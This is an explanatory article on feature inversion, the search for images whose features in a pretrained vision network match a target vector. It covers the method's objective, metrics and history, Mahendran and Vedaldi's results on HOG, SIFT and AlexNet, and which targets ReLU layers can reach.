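# Feature inversion: finding images that match a pretrained vision network's features

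## What it means to invert a feature vector

Feature inversion is a method for finding an image that makes a neural network produce a chosen output. A vision network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which other software uses to name the object in the picture, match a face or search for similar photographs. Feature inversion starts with the list and adjusts the pixels of an image until the network's output matches it. Researchers use the method to learn what a network retains of its input. Attackers can use it to rebuild a private photograph from stored numbers, or to make a picture that a network confuses with a different one.

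A *feature extractor* is a fixed, pretrained network that maps an image to a *feature vector*, the numbers that a chosen layer of the network outputs for that image. The *target vector* is the feature vector that the optimised image should produce.

### From pixels to features

Most work on inversion concerns convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, sums the products, adds a constant, and writes the result to an output map. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives large values, positive or negative, at vertical edges. Each filter produces one map, or channel, and a layer usually has dozens or hundreds of channels.

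The sums then pass through a ReLU, the function $\max(0, a)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map. Pooling shrinks the maps. Max pooling, for example, keeps the largest value in each small window and discards its position within the window. After several such rounds, many networks end in fully connected layers, where every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

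*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) inverts a network that closely follows AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The input is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. The patch of the image that a value depends on grows from 11 pixels wide in the first layer to 163 pixels wide in the fifth convolutional layer. The first fully connected layer outputs 4,096 numbers and the last outputs 1,000, one for each category in the training data.

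Any of these layers can supply the feature vector, and a deep layer's output can be larger than the image. In ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, the third stage outputs 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 values and the fourth outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7, according to *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026). The third stage therefore produces 200,704 numbers and the fourth 100,352, compared with 150,528 in the 224-by-224 colour input image. These counts alone don't determine whether inversion will work, because many of the numbers may be redundant.

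"Pretrained" means that the network's weights come from earlier training, typically on classifying a large collection such as the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. "Frozen" means that the weights stay fixed afterwards. The extractor is then a function $f$ that always gives the same vector for the same image.

A vision transformer computes its features differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector (768 numbers in the paper's smallest model). It then adds a code for the patch's position. Self-attention layers give each patch a weighted blend of information from all the others, with weights that depend on the content. Unlike a convolution, which combines only neighbouring pixels, self-attention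 spans the whole image from the first layer on. An extra learned vector, the class token, passes through the same layers as the patches, and its final state is the feature vector. Instead of ReLU, the transformer uses GELU, a smooth function of similar shape that dips slightly below zero, and its final normalisation step usually leaves both positive and negative entries. This affects which target vectors an image can produce.

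### The objective, and how the gradient reaches the pixels

With $f$ for the extractor and $t$ for the target vector, the basic problem is

$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ ranges over images with permitted pixel values. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, state the problem in this general form and define the answer as a set of images. That is the right way to put it, because several images can do equally well. An image with $f(x) = t$ exactly is a *pre-image* of $t$. A target vector may have many pre-images or none.

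The search is gradient descent on the pixels, and each round goes as follows.

1. Run the current image through the layers and compute the error $e = f(x) - t$. The derivative of the squared distance with respect to the network's output is $2e$.
2. Carry this derivative backwards one layer at a time. If $J_k$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of layer $k$, the chain rule gives the gradient at the pixels as $g = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_L^\top \, 2e$. A convolution contributes its own weights to the product. A ReLU multiplies by one where its input was positive and by zero where it was negative.
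3. Change the image by a small step against the gradient, $x \leftarrow x - \eta g$, and start again.

Inversion uses backpropagation, the same calculation that trains networks. Training computes derivatives with respect to the weights and then changes the weights, whereas inversion holds the weights constant and changes only the pixels. In the simplest version that Onoo and colleagues ran, the image starts as random pixels and is optimized for 10,000 steps, with an initial step size of 0.01.

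Most methods add something to this basic search. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) divides earlier methods into two groups. Some optimise the image under an *image prior*, a penalty or generator that steers the search towards natural-looking pictures. Others train a separate network to do the inversion. Neither approach guarantees an exact match. The objective is not convex, so a remaining error may mean that the search got stuck or that no image produces the target features.

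### A network with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the network outputs only their sum: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$. The original image is (0.9, 0.1), so the target is 1.

If the search starts at (0.2, 0.4), the output is 0.6, the error is −0.4, and the derivative with respect to each pixel is −0.8. A step of size 0.25 adds 0.2 to both pixels, giving (0.4, 0.6). The output is now exactly 1, so the loss is zero and the search ends. The image is still wrong, because its brighter pixel is on the right and the original's was on the left.

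Further optimisation would not help, because every point on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is a pre-image. The two entries of the gradient are always equal, so the difference between the pixels stays the same as at the starting point. A search that starts at (0.7, 0.1) ends at (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the true image only by luck. A preference for smooth images would pick (0.5, 0.5), which is also wrong. The number of pre-images depends on the target. A target of 2 has only one, (1, 1), and a target of 3 has none.

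Deep networks can also map visibly different images to nearly the same features. Mahendran and Vedaldi show five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from its 1,000 final numbers, all practically equivalent for the network. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) inverted a late layer of ResNet-18 for 16 images, with three random starts each, 2,000 steps and a smoothness penalty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction, the reconstructions' features scored 0.958 against those of the originals, but their pixels scored only 0.035. Reconstructions of the same image from different starts scored only 0.101 against one another.

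The ambiguity cannot shrink at deeper layers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two images give the same output at one layer of a feedforward network, they also do so at every later layer, as long as no connection bypasses that layer.

### Three aims

People run this procedure for quite different reasons, and a result that counts as success for one purpose can be a failure for another.

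Someone who has a feature vector, perhaps from a leaked database, may want to recover the photograph it was computed from. The search starts from noise or from whatever general knowledge of such images is available. Success is measured by *image match*, which is how close the optimised image is to the original, in pixels or to the eye. The person doing the recovery cannot measure this because they do not have the original. They can only check the *feature match*, which is how close the optimised image's features are to the target vector. As the two-pixel network shows, the feature match can be good even when the image match is poor. Researchers who test such attacks have the originals, so they can report both.

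The gradient search above requires *white-box* access, which includes the network's weights and gradients. With *black-box* access, an attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, but an attack is still possible. In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) query a face classifier with other faces and train a second network to map the outputs back to images.

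**Constructing an image with chosen features.** This time the starting image matters a great deal. In the formulation of Sabour and colleagues, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reproduces, there is a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$, and the task is

$$\min_x \lVert f(x) - f(x_g) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s \rVert_\infty < \delta,$$

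so that no pixel value moves by as much as $\delta$. The method needs a guide image and a choice of layer but no class label, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The guide image is dispensable too: the procedure in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) accepts any vector as the target. Success is a close feature match to the guide in an image that still looks like the source. If the result came to resemble the guide, the attempt would have failed.

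To study what features retain, a researcher who has the weights and the original image starts from noise, so that the target vector is the only information about the image that enters the search. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) explicitly look for images that differ from the original but share its features, since the differences reveal what the network ignores. A poor image match is therefore a finding, provided the features match closely enough. They also check that the network assigns the reconstruction to the same class as the original.

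Feather and colleagues turned these requirements into a pass-or-fail test. A synthetic image passes only if the network gives it the same class as the original and its features match the original's far better, on each of three measures, than the features of randomly paired natural images match each other. They then asked people to sort the passing images into 16 categories. People did little better than chance on images made from the deepest layers.

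Studies of this third kind can use information that an attacker would not have. Shu reports an alternative method with a pixel agreement of 0.939 on the same 16 images, far above the 0.035 of the ordinary search. The method may well help to explain a network, but it is no use to someone who lacks the photograph, because it works with activations and derivatives computed from the original image.

Feature inversion differs from three problems with similar names or methods. Class-level model inversion, which Yang and colleagues call training class inference, looks for a representative image of a whole class, such as one person's face, without matching any particular image's feature vector. Gradient inversion reconstructs training images from the weight gradients that participants in joint training send to one another. Activation maximisation changes an image to make one unit of the network respond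 as strongly as possible, so it has no target vector. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys this method.

### Measuring the match

The literature uses a handful of measures, mostly the first two for features and the rest for images.

| Measure | What it computes | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | $\lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2 / \lVert t \rVert^2$ | 0 |
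| Cosine similarity | $\langle a, b \rangle / (\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert)$, the agreement in direction of two vectors | 1 |
| Pixel correlation | Cosine similarity after subtracting each image's mean value | 1 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | $10 \log_{10}(M^2/\text{MSE})$ in decibels, with $M$ the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared pixel error | Infinite |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in local brightness, contrast and pattern, averaged over small windows | 1 |
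| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Weighted distance between the two images' activations in a separate pretrained network | 0 |

A raw distance between feature vectors can't be interpreted without knowing how spread out the network's features are. Mahendran and Vedaldi observe that a distance of 0.1 can be very large if the features lie close together, and a distance of 100,000 can be small if they are spread out. They therefore divide by $\lVert t \rVert^2$ in the objective they optimise. When reporting errors, they instead divide by the average distance between the features of different test images, so error percentages from different papers may not be comparable.

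Cosine similarity avoids the problem of scale by ignoring vector length. Features exactly twice the target have a perfect cosine of 1, but a normalised squared error of 1, the same error as an all-zero output. Cosine similarity also needs a baseline. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the cosine between two such vectors cannot fall below zero, and the features of unrelated images may score well above that. Random pairs, which Feather and colleagues used for comparison, are therefore a good baseline.

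The image measures also disagree with each other. In the two-pixel example, the original (0.9, 0.1) and the reconstruction (0.4, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.64, which seems passable, but their PSNR is 6 decibels, which is very poor, and their correlation is −1 (with two pixels it can only be 1 or −1). LPIPS has a different problem because it also compares features, only from another network. An image optimised against one network may score well on LPIPS partly because both networks are insensitive to the same differences between images.

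The size at which images are compared can change which inversion method scores better. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) compared a learned decoder with a method that uses the original image's activations, on 32-pixel photographs enlarged to 224 pixels. At 224 pixels, the decoder had the higher SSIM, 0.603 to 0.329. When the same outputs were compared at 32 pixels, the other method scored higher, 0.444 to 0.275, and the LPIPS ranking also reversed.

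## Inversion by gradient descent, from 1986 to the first deep networks in 2015

Gradient descent on a network's input is about as old as the wide use of backpropagation. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, noted that a network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and that any two of these can be used to solve for the third. Running the network forwards gives the output, and training gives the weights. Williams worked out the remaining case, which holds the weights and the desired output fixed and adjusts the input until the network produces that output.

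The tiny test network took three letters as input and output the sound of the middle one, out of nine possible phonemes. It was trained on seven words: can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. Williams then froze the weights, set the unknown letter units to a small value (typically 0.1) and ran about 50 descent steps towards a chosen sound. With c and r fixed on either side, the vowel of "car" gave the letter a. The same vowel between c and n gave o, as in "con". In another test, Williams supplied the sounds of "was" one at a time. After the second sound the best spelling was "wos", and adding the final z changed the o to a.

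Williams wrote that inversion is generally underdetermined, so one must either satisfy several targets at once or accept the solution nearest to some starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the same iterative search for any continuous multilayer network. They also found that the solution is not unique and depends on where the search starts.

### Inverting hand-designed descriptors

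Before deep networks became standard, most vision software described photographs with formulas that people had designed. Two of the best known, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), start from the brightness gradient at each pixel, which is the direction and strength of the change in brightness there. They sort the gradients by direction, into 8 bins for SIFT and 18 for HOG, and add up the strengths in each bin over a small square cell. They then group neighbouring cells into blocks and rescale each block's values, as a vector, to a standard length. A SIFT descriptor covers 4 by 4 cells with 8 directions each, so it contains 128 numbers.

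These steps discard a lot of information about the image. An edge can shift within its cell with little effect on the histogram, the rescaling removes absolute contrast, and SIFT does not record colour, so it was not obvious how much of a picture could be recovered from the descriptors.

Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (2011), showed that much of an image can be recovered from its local descriptors. They were concerned that a copyright holder might send descriptors to an outside search company to avoid sending the pictures themselves. Their method uses a database of other photographs rather than gradient descent. For each described region of the unknown image, it finds the most similar descriptor in the database, copies the corresponding patch, and warps it to the region's recorded position and shape. It pastes large patches first and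 small ones on top, adjusts colours and brightness at the seams, and fills the remaining gaps by smooth interpolation.

The database held 1,491 holiday photographs with about 6.8 million descriptors. Even when it contained no picture of the same scene, people could usually tell what the reconstruction showed. Buildings and text came out better than plants or people. Cars were visible, but not their brands, and a face was recognisable only if it was large. Colours were unreliable, and a black-and-white photograph came back in colour. Reconstruction generally failed for pictures with fewer than about 100 described regions. Weinzaepfel and colleagues judged these results by eye. The attack needs the position and shape of every region as well as its descriptor.

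In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) inverted HOG features to see why object detectors made strange mistakes, such as finding a car in a patch of sea water. They first tried gradient descent on the pixels, estimating the derivatives numerically, but got poor results. They suspected the causes were HOG's sensitivity to noise and the many local minima.

The main method learns two matched dictionaries from about a million image patches. One dictionary, $U$, contains pieces of images, and the other, $V$, contains the corresponding pieces of HOG descriptors. The method looks for a short list of coefficients $\alpha$ such that $V\alpha$ is close to the target descriptor, then outputs the image $U\alpha$, all in under two seconds. The sea water and other false alarms looked like cars when inverted, which suggested that the features were at fault and that a better learning algorithm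 would not have helped much.

Vondrick and colleagues scored the images in two ways, which ranked the methods differently. A baseline that averaged the database patches most similar to the target had the best pixel correlation with the originals, 0.671 against 0.637 for the paired dictionaries. But when people sorted 2,000 inverted patches into 20 object categories, they were right 38.3% of the time with the dictionaries and 28.2% with the averages, where guessing would give 5%. Averaging over many possible images produces a blur, which correlates well with the original pixels but is hard to recognise.

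The dictionaries did not recover all the information in HOG. After running for a few days, a crude search recovered finer detail by drawing random triangles and keeping each one that improved the reconstruction.

### Different images with the same descriptor

These reconstructions seem to conflict with another result of the period. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered one image so that it kept its appearance but had the HOG descriptor of another. If pictures of different things can share a descriptor, it is hard to see how anyone could recover the right picture from it.

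The result from Tatu and colleagues is narrower than later accounts suggest. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe it as making any two images nearly identical in SIFT space, but Tatu and colleagues report success for HOG when the patches overlap minimally, and less success as the overlap grows. This makes sense because with more overlap, each pixel contributes to more histograms, so a matching image has to satisfy more conditions at once.

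Mahendran and Vedaldi also offer a more general explanation. The impostors contain structured, high-frequency noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural photograph. A descriptor can therefore have many pre-images but only a few that look natural, and those few may closely resemble the original. An inversion method biased toward natural-looking images tends to find one of them. On this view both results are correct, and a good reconstruction shows that the descriptor and the bias toward natural images together come close to determining the image, not that the descriptor determines it alone. The same applies to feature adversaries, the deep-network counterpart of these impostors.

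### The method of Mahendran and Vedaldi

Mahendran and Vedaldi used one gradient method to invert SIFT, HOG and every layer of a deep network, in a paper that first appeared in 2014 and then at a computer vision conference in 2015. Gradient descent on the input was nearly thirty years old by then, but they added an image prior and applied the method to a modern network.

The search starts from random noise and uses only the target vector. DeConvNet, an earlier visualisation method by Zeiler and Fergus, instead sends activations backwards through the network, and it also needs information from the intermediate layers, such as the position of the largest value in each pooling region. DeConvNet therefore helps to explain how an output arose, whereas inversion tests what information the output alone retains.

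With $f$ for the extractor and $t$ for the target vector, the quantity to minimise is

$$E(x) = \frac{\lVert f(\sigma x) - t \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2} + \lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x) + \lambda_V R_V(x).$$

The first term is the normalised squared error. The constant $\sigma$ is the average length of a natural image's pixel vector. It lets the optimiser work with an $x$ of length about one while the network still receives pixel values in the range its first layers were trained on.

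The second term keeps pixel values from running away:

$$R_\alpha(x) = \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha, \qquad \alpha = 6,$$

where $x$ is the image after subtracting its mean. With so large an exponent, the penalty barely touches ordinary values but rises steeply for extreme ones. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its cost by 64.

The third term is a version of *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

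$$R_V(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big( h_{ij}^2 + v_{ij}^2 \big)^{\beta/2},$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the difference between the pixel in row $i$, column $j$ and its right-hand neighbour, and $v_{ij}$ is the difference between that pixel and the one below it.

For colour images, both penalties are summed over the three channels.

Ordinary total variation has $\beta = 1$, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it left isolated bright or dark spikes in the reconstruction. If brightness must rise by 1 along a row of pixels, a sharp jump and a gentle slope of ten 0.1 steps both have a penalty of 1. In two dimensions, the penalty for a flat spot is roughly its height times its perimeter, so a smaller spot has a lower penalty. Networks that skip pixels or use max pooling constrain the image more tightly at some places than at others. The penalty is then lowest when the required brightness is at exactly those places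 and the surroundings are flat.

Setting $\beta = 2$ changes the arithmetic. The single jump still costs 1, but the ten small steps now cost $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, so the optimiser spreads the change out and the spikes disappear. The price is that real edges become blurred too. An exponent below 1 would match the gradients of natural photographs better, but it makes the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on $\beta = 2$ for their experiments. (They later pointed out that with this exponent the penalty is really a quadratic norm, although the name total variation stuck.)

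The weights come from a rough calculation meant to give every term a similar size. If the pixels of $\sigma x$ have magnitude about $B$, where $B = 128$ for most networks, then each entry of $x$ is about $B/\sigma$ and $R_\alpha$ is about $HW(B/\sigma)^\alpha$ for an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels. Dividing by this number brings the penalty to about 1, which suggests

$$\lambda_\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma^\alpha}{HWB^\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_V \approx \frac{\sigma^\beta}{HW(aB)^\beta}.$$

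Here $a$ is the typical difference between neighbouring pixels as a fraction of $B$, such as 1%. These are only starting values. In the experiments, $\lambda_\alpha$ was always $2.16 \times 10^8$, while $\lambda_V$ ranged from 0.5 to 50.

The optimiser is gradient descent with momentum:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu - \eta \nabla E(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mu.$$

The vector $\mu$ accumulates recent gradients. The steps grow to ten times their initial size if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and largely cancel if it flips back and forth. The search runs for a few hundred iterations at a fixed step size $\eta$, then reduces $\eta$ tenfold and continues until the image stops changing.

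### Results on HOG and SIFT

Backpropagation needs derivatives, which the standard HOG and SIFT software did not compute, so Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt both descriptors as small convolutional networks. A filter measures how strongly the image gradient points in a given direction, a ReLU-like step assigns it to a bin, and further filters pool the results. The networks' outputs were numerically indistinguishable from the reference software's.

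They tested the method on 100 photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They divided the reported errors by the average feature distance between test photographs, so using a different test photograph as the reconstruction would give an error of 100% on average.

| Descriptor | Method | Feature error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgles | 66.2% |
| HOG | Gradient descent with priors | 28.1% |
| HOG with smooth direction bins | Gradient descent with priors | 10.7% |
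| Dense SIFT | Gradient descent with priors | 10.9% |

Gradient descent took about 60 seconds per image on the same processor, compared with two or three for HOGgles. Mahendran and Vedaldi also thought its reconstructions looked better. The numerical comparison somewhat favours their method, though, because it minimises the distance to the target features directly, whereas HOGgles never computes the features of the image it outputs. They also did not repeat the test that HOGgles had done well on, in which people named the objects in HOG reconstructions.

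Vondrick and colleagues had also tried a direct search, restricted to combinations of natural image patterns, but it did not clearly outperform their dictionaries. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their success to the choice of penalty and to having exact derivatives. Their method differed from the earlier attempt in both respects, so comparing the two can't show how much each contributed.

In Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 extension, the errors on HOG are 60.1% for HOGgles and 36.6% for gradient descent. The extension divides the error by the length of the target vector and uses different settings, so the smaller gap between the two methods is not a correction of the first result.

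The fall from 28.1% to 10.7% comes from a small change to HOG. The standard version assigns each gradient to a single direction bin. Each of the 18 bins is 20 degrees wide, so an edge can rotate within one without changing the descriptor. The derivative with respect to the angle is then zero, which gives the optimiser no information about which way to turn the edge. The modified version divides each gradient between neighbouring bins, as SIFT does, so every small rotation changes the descriptor.

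Dense SIFT had nearly the same error as the modified HOG, but its reconstructions were much more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's heavier rescaling of blocks, which discards more of the image. Similar feature errors evidently do not imply similar image quality when the features differ.

### Results on AlexNet

They inverted every layer of the deep network, a close copy of AlexNet, for 100 validation photographs not used in its training, at three strengths of the smoothness penalty. The entries below are average feature errors in per cent, and bold marks the strength they chose for each layer. "Norm" is a step that rescales each value according to its neighbours in other channels, and "fc" means fully connected.

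| Layer | $\lambda_V = 0.5$ | $\lambda_V = 5$ | $\lambda_V = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | **10.0** | 20.2 | 40.8 |
| relu1 | **11.3** | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| pool1 | **21.9** | 30.3 | 54.1 |
| norm1 | **20.3** | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| conv2 | **12.4** | 20.0 | 39.7 |
| relu2 | **12.9** | 17.4 | 32.8 |
| pool2 | 15.5 | **18.2** | 32.7 |
| norm2 | 15.9 | **18.4** | 32.4 |
| conv3 | 14.5 | **14.4** | 25.6 |
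| relu3 | 16.5 | **15.1** | 26.9 |
| conv4 | 14.9 | **13.3** | 23.3 |
| relu4 | 13.8 | **14.0** | 23.9 |
| conv5 | 12.6 | 15.4 | **25.7** |
| relu5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | **20.1** |
| pool5 | 16.6 | 15.5 | **19.0** |
| fc6 | 12.4 | 14.2 | **18.6** |
| relu6 | 15.8 | 13.7 | **18.7** |
| fc7 | 12.8 | 15.4 | **17.1** |
| relu7 | 10.5 | 10.8 | **15.5** |
| fc8 | 5.3 | 5.9 | **8.5** |

Mahendran and Vedaldi had expected a deep network to be considerably harder to invert than HOG, but at the chosen settings only four of the twenty layers have an error above 20%. The last layer has the lowest error, 8.5%, even under the strongest penalty. Raising the penalty a hundredfold quadruples the error at the first layer, from 10.0% to 40.8%, but adds only about three percentage points at the last.

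They chose the settings partly by looking at the images. For the deepest layers, a weaker penalty would have given a lower feature error, but they preferred the stronger one because its images were easier to interpret.

### Why the last layer is easy to match and hard to invert

Despite the low error, reconstructions from the last layer look much less like the originals than those from early layers. The paper gives no pixel errors, but its figures show the difference clearly.

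The output has far fewer values than the input, which explains most of this. Near any given image, a small change $\delta$ in the pixels changes the output by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives, with 1,000 rows (one for each output) and 154,587 columns (one for each input value). The pixels can therefore change in at least 153,587 independent directions with no first-order effect on the output. Because so many images satisfy the target, the optimiser finds one easily, but that image need not resemble the original.

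The first layer, by contrast, produces more numbers than the image contains. Its 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide and moving 4 pixels at a time, give 96 maps of 55 by 55 values, or 290,400 numbers. They aren't all independent, but each depends on only a small patch of the image, and together they tightly constrain the image. A smoothness penalty that pulls the image away from the original therefore immediately increases the feature error.

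Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the role of the penalty by weakening it for the last layers. The features still matched very accurately, as the left-hand column of the table also suggests, but the images were mostly random high-frequency patterns and barely resembled natural pictures. These images are AlexNet's equivalent of the HOG impostors, but nobody had to design them, because gradient descent from noise produces them without a strong penalty.

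Some of what appears in a deep reconstruction therefore comes from the penalty. The smooth surfaces, for example, are not evidence that the last layer stores smooth surfaces. But the penalty depends only on the size of pixel values and the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it contains no information about birds or foxes. If a reconstruction from 1,000 numbers contains a recognisable beak, the beak must come from the network and the target vector. Such a simple prior has the advantage of allowing this inference, which would not hold for a learned decoder, because the decoder was trained on many photographs and could add a plausible beak itself.

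The network can also introduce visual features that the original image lacks. Many reconstructions had large green areas. The smoothness penalty treats all colour channels alike, and the green remained when Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalty. It also appeared in reconstructions of ten other photographs that contained no green patches, and with a network trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They concluded that the green was a property of the networks, but did not explain where it came from.

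### What each layer appeared to keep

Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the output of the first few layers is essentially enough to recover the image. The later convolutional layers also preserve its photographic appearance, though the picture gets fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers with 4,096 outputs are instead composed of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Some of these parts are still identifiable even in reconstructions from the final 1,000 numbers, which are only category scores.

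The results were similar for an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the ImageNet categories. Reconstructions from every layer retained the pattern's distinctive visual features, so the deep layers store more than the name of the nearest category.

Later researchers replaced the smoothness penalty with learned decoders or an untrained generator network (*Deep Image Prior*), and changed how such reconstructions are interpreted. A blurred or scrambled image may result from a weak prior or a poor search, as well as from information lost in the network. The faithful reconstructions from early layers are therefore safer evidence than the poor ones from deep layers, because a search that starts from noise with such a generic prior is unlikely to produce a detailed likeness unless the features contain the details.

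The method can also invert part of a layer. When Mahendran and Vedaldi used only the central 5 by 5 positions of each convolutional layer as the target, the penalty left the rest of the image blank, and the visible area showed which pixels mattered. In some layers this area was much smaller than the patch that could in theory affect those values. AlexNet's early layers consist of two separate groups of channels. Inverting them one at a time showed that one group had specialised in colour and the other in sharp edges and brightness, without being trained to do so.

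### Restarts as a test of invariance

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times from different random noise and compared the results, because a single reconstruction can't show what a layer discards. For a photograph of a flamingo, the bird became more deformed in reconstructions from deeper layers. Reconstructions from the last two stages, relu7 and fc8, contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. The network can evidently name the animal with little information about where its parts are.

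Such differences could also arise because some of the searches got stuck. The 2016 extension tests this by running the search from 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. The feature errors of a photograph's 24 results typically had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so no search did much worse than the others. The errors varied more with the strongest penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi recommend for the deepest layers, where the reconstructions vary most. For those layers they rely on whether the network assigns the reconstruction to the same category as the original, which it did more than 80% of the time in most cases with a suitable penalty.

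The extension applied the same test to VGG-VD-16, a deeper network. Reconstructions of a wading bird from one of the network's last convolutional layers differed in the position of the legs. Reconstructions of an abstract painting kept the overall texture, but the corners, edges and colours of individual patches varied. In a reconstruction from a fully connected layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original.

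If restarts produce different images with equally low feature errors, that is good evidence of invariance. Agreement between restarts is much weaker evidence that the features determine the image. In the earlier example of a network that outputs the sum of two pixels, adding a smoothness penalty means the search minimises $(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which has a single minimum at (0.5, 0.5) for any positive $\lambda$. Every restart ends there, even though the target does not determine how brightness is divided between the pixels. The penalty can also hide ambiguity in a deep network by favouring the same solution on every restart.

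One remedy is to penalise each new inversion for resembling the earlier ones. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) added such a penalty to the paired dictionaries in *Visualizing Object Detection Features*. The penalty can apply to colours, edges or a chosen region of the image. On 2,000 image patches and the last convolutional stage of AlexNet, the colour version gave more varied images than simpler alternatives did at the same distance in feature space. However, the images were blurry, and many of the differences were slight, such as a small change in the hue of a cat or the grass under a bird. The blur probably comes more from the dictionaries than from the penalty, because the first inversion, made without the penalty, is no sharper.

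## ReLU outputs and clipped targets

The early experiments took every target vector from a real picture, so that picture was always an exact answer. Many later uses of inversion start from a vector that no image produced. If the layer ends in a ReLU and the vector has negative entries, no image can match it exactly. One response is *target clipping*, which sets the negative entries to zero before the search starts. Clipping is often harmless, but it can change the answer, and for some extractors it is a mistake.

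Target clipping changes the features the search tries to match, whereas *pixel clipping* forces the image back into the permitted range of pixel values after each step. The algorithm in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, for example, clips pixels to between 0 and 255. It also rounds a copy to whole numbers, since an image file can't store fractions, but continues the search from the unrounded version.

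### Which vectors a layer can output

A ReLU layer cannot output negative numbers, and it usually cannot output most non-negative vectors either. In a layer $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b)$ with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, as long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear map of the input plus a constant, so it lies on a flat piece with at most $n$ dimensions. There are finitely many such pieces, so if $m$ is larger than $n$, together they have zero volume in the output space, just as a few lines have zero area in a plane. AlexNet's first layer maps 154,587 numbers to 290,400, so it almost certainly could not output a non-negative vector picked at random.

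This argument fails when a layer has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, as deep layers often do. But pixel values are still limited, and features tend to rise and fall together. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that an input that excites one feature usually excites many others to some extent. The network's response to an optimised image can therefore differ substantially from the target vector.

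For one layer there is an exact test. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, write the condition $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+b) = t$ as

$$a_i \cdot x + b_i = t_i \ \text{ where } t_i > 0, \qquad a_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ where } t_i = 0,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$. They use this to describe the pre-images of outputs that real inputs produced, but it works equally well as a test of whether a target is reachable. The conditions are all linear, and so are the limits on pixel values, so a standard linear-programming solver can determine whether a suitable $x$ exists.

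Deeper networks are much harder to check. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that even for a two-layer network with a single output, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network can produce every real number. In practice, people run the search and see how close it gets to the target.

### Where unreachable targets come from

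Noise is the simplest source of negative target values. If a unit is off for an image, its feature is zero, so adding symmetric noise makes it negative half the time. Onoo and colleagues add Gaussian noise to VGG19 features and minimise the plain squared distance to the noisy vector. Optimisation in feature space can also produce negative targets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts feature vectors by gradient descent to damage a classifier, and its published algorithm has no step that keeps the entries non-negative. Targets predicted by another model can be negative too. Onoo and colleagues mention studies that predict a network's features from noisy brain recordings, and an ordinary regression model can predict a negative value for a feature that can't have one.

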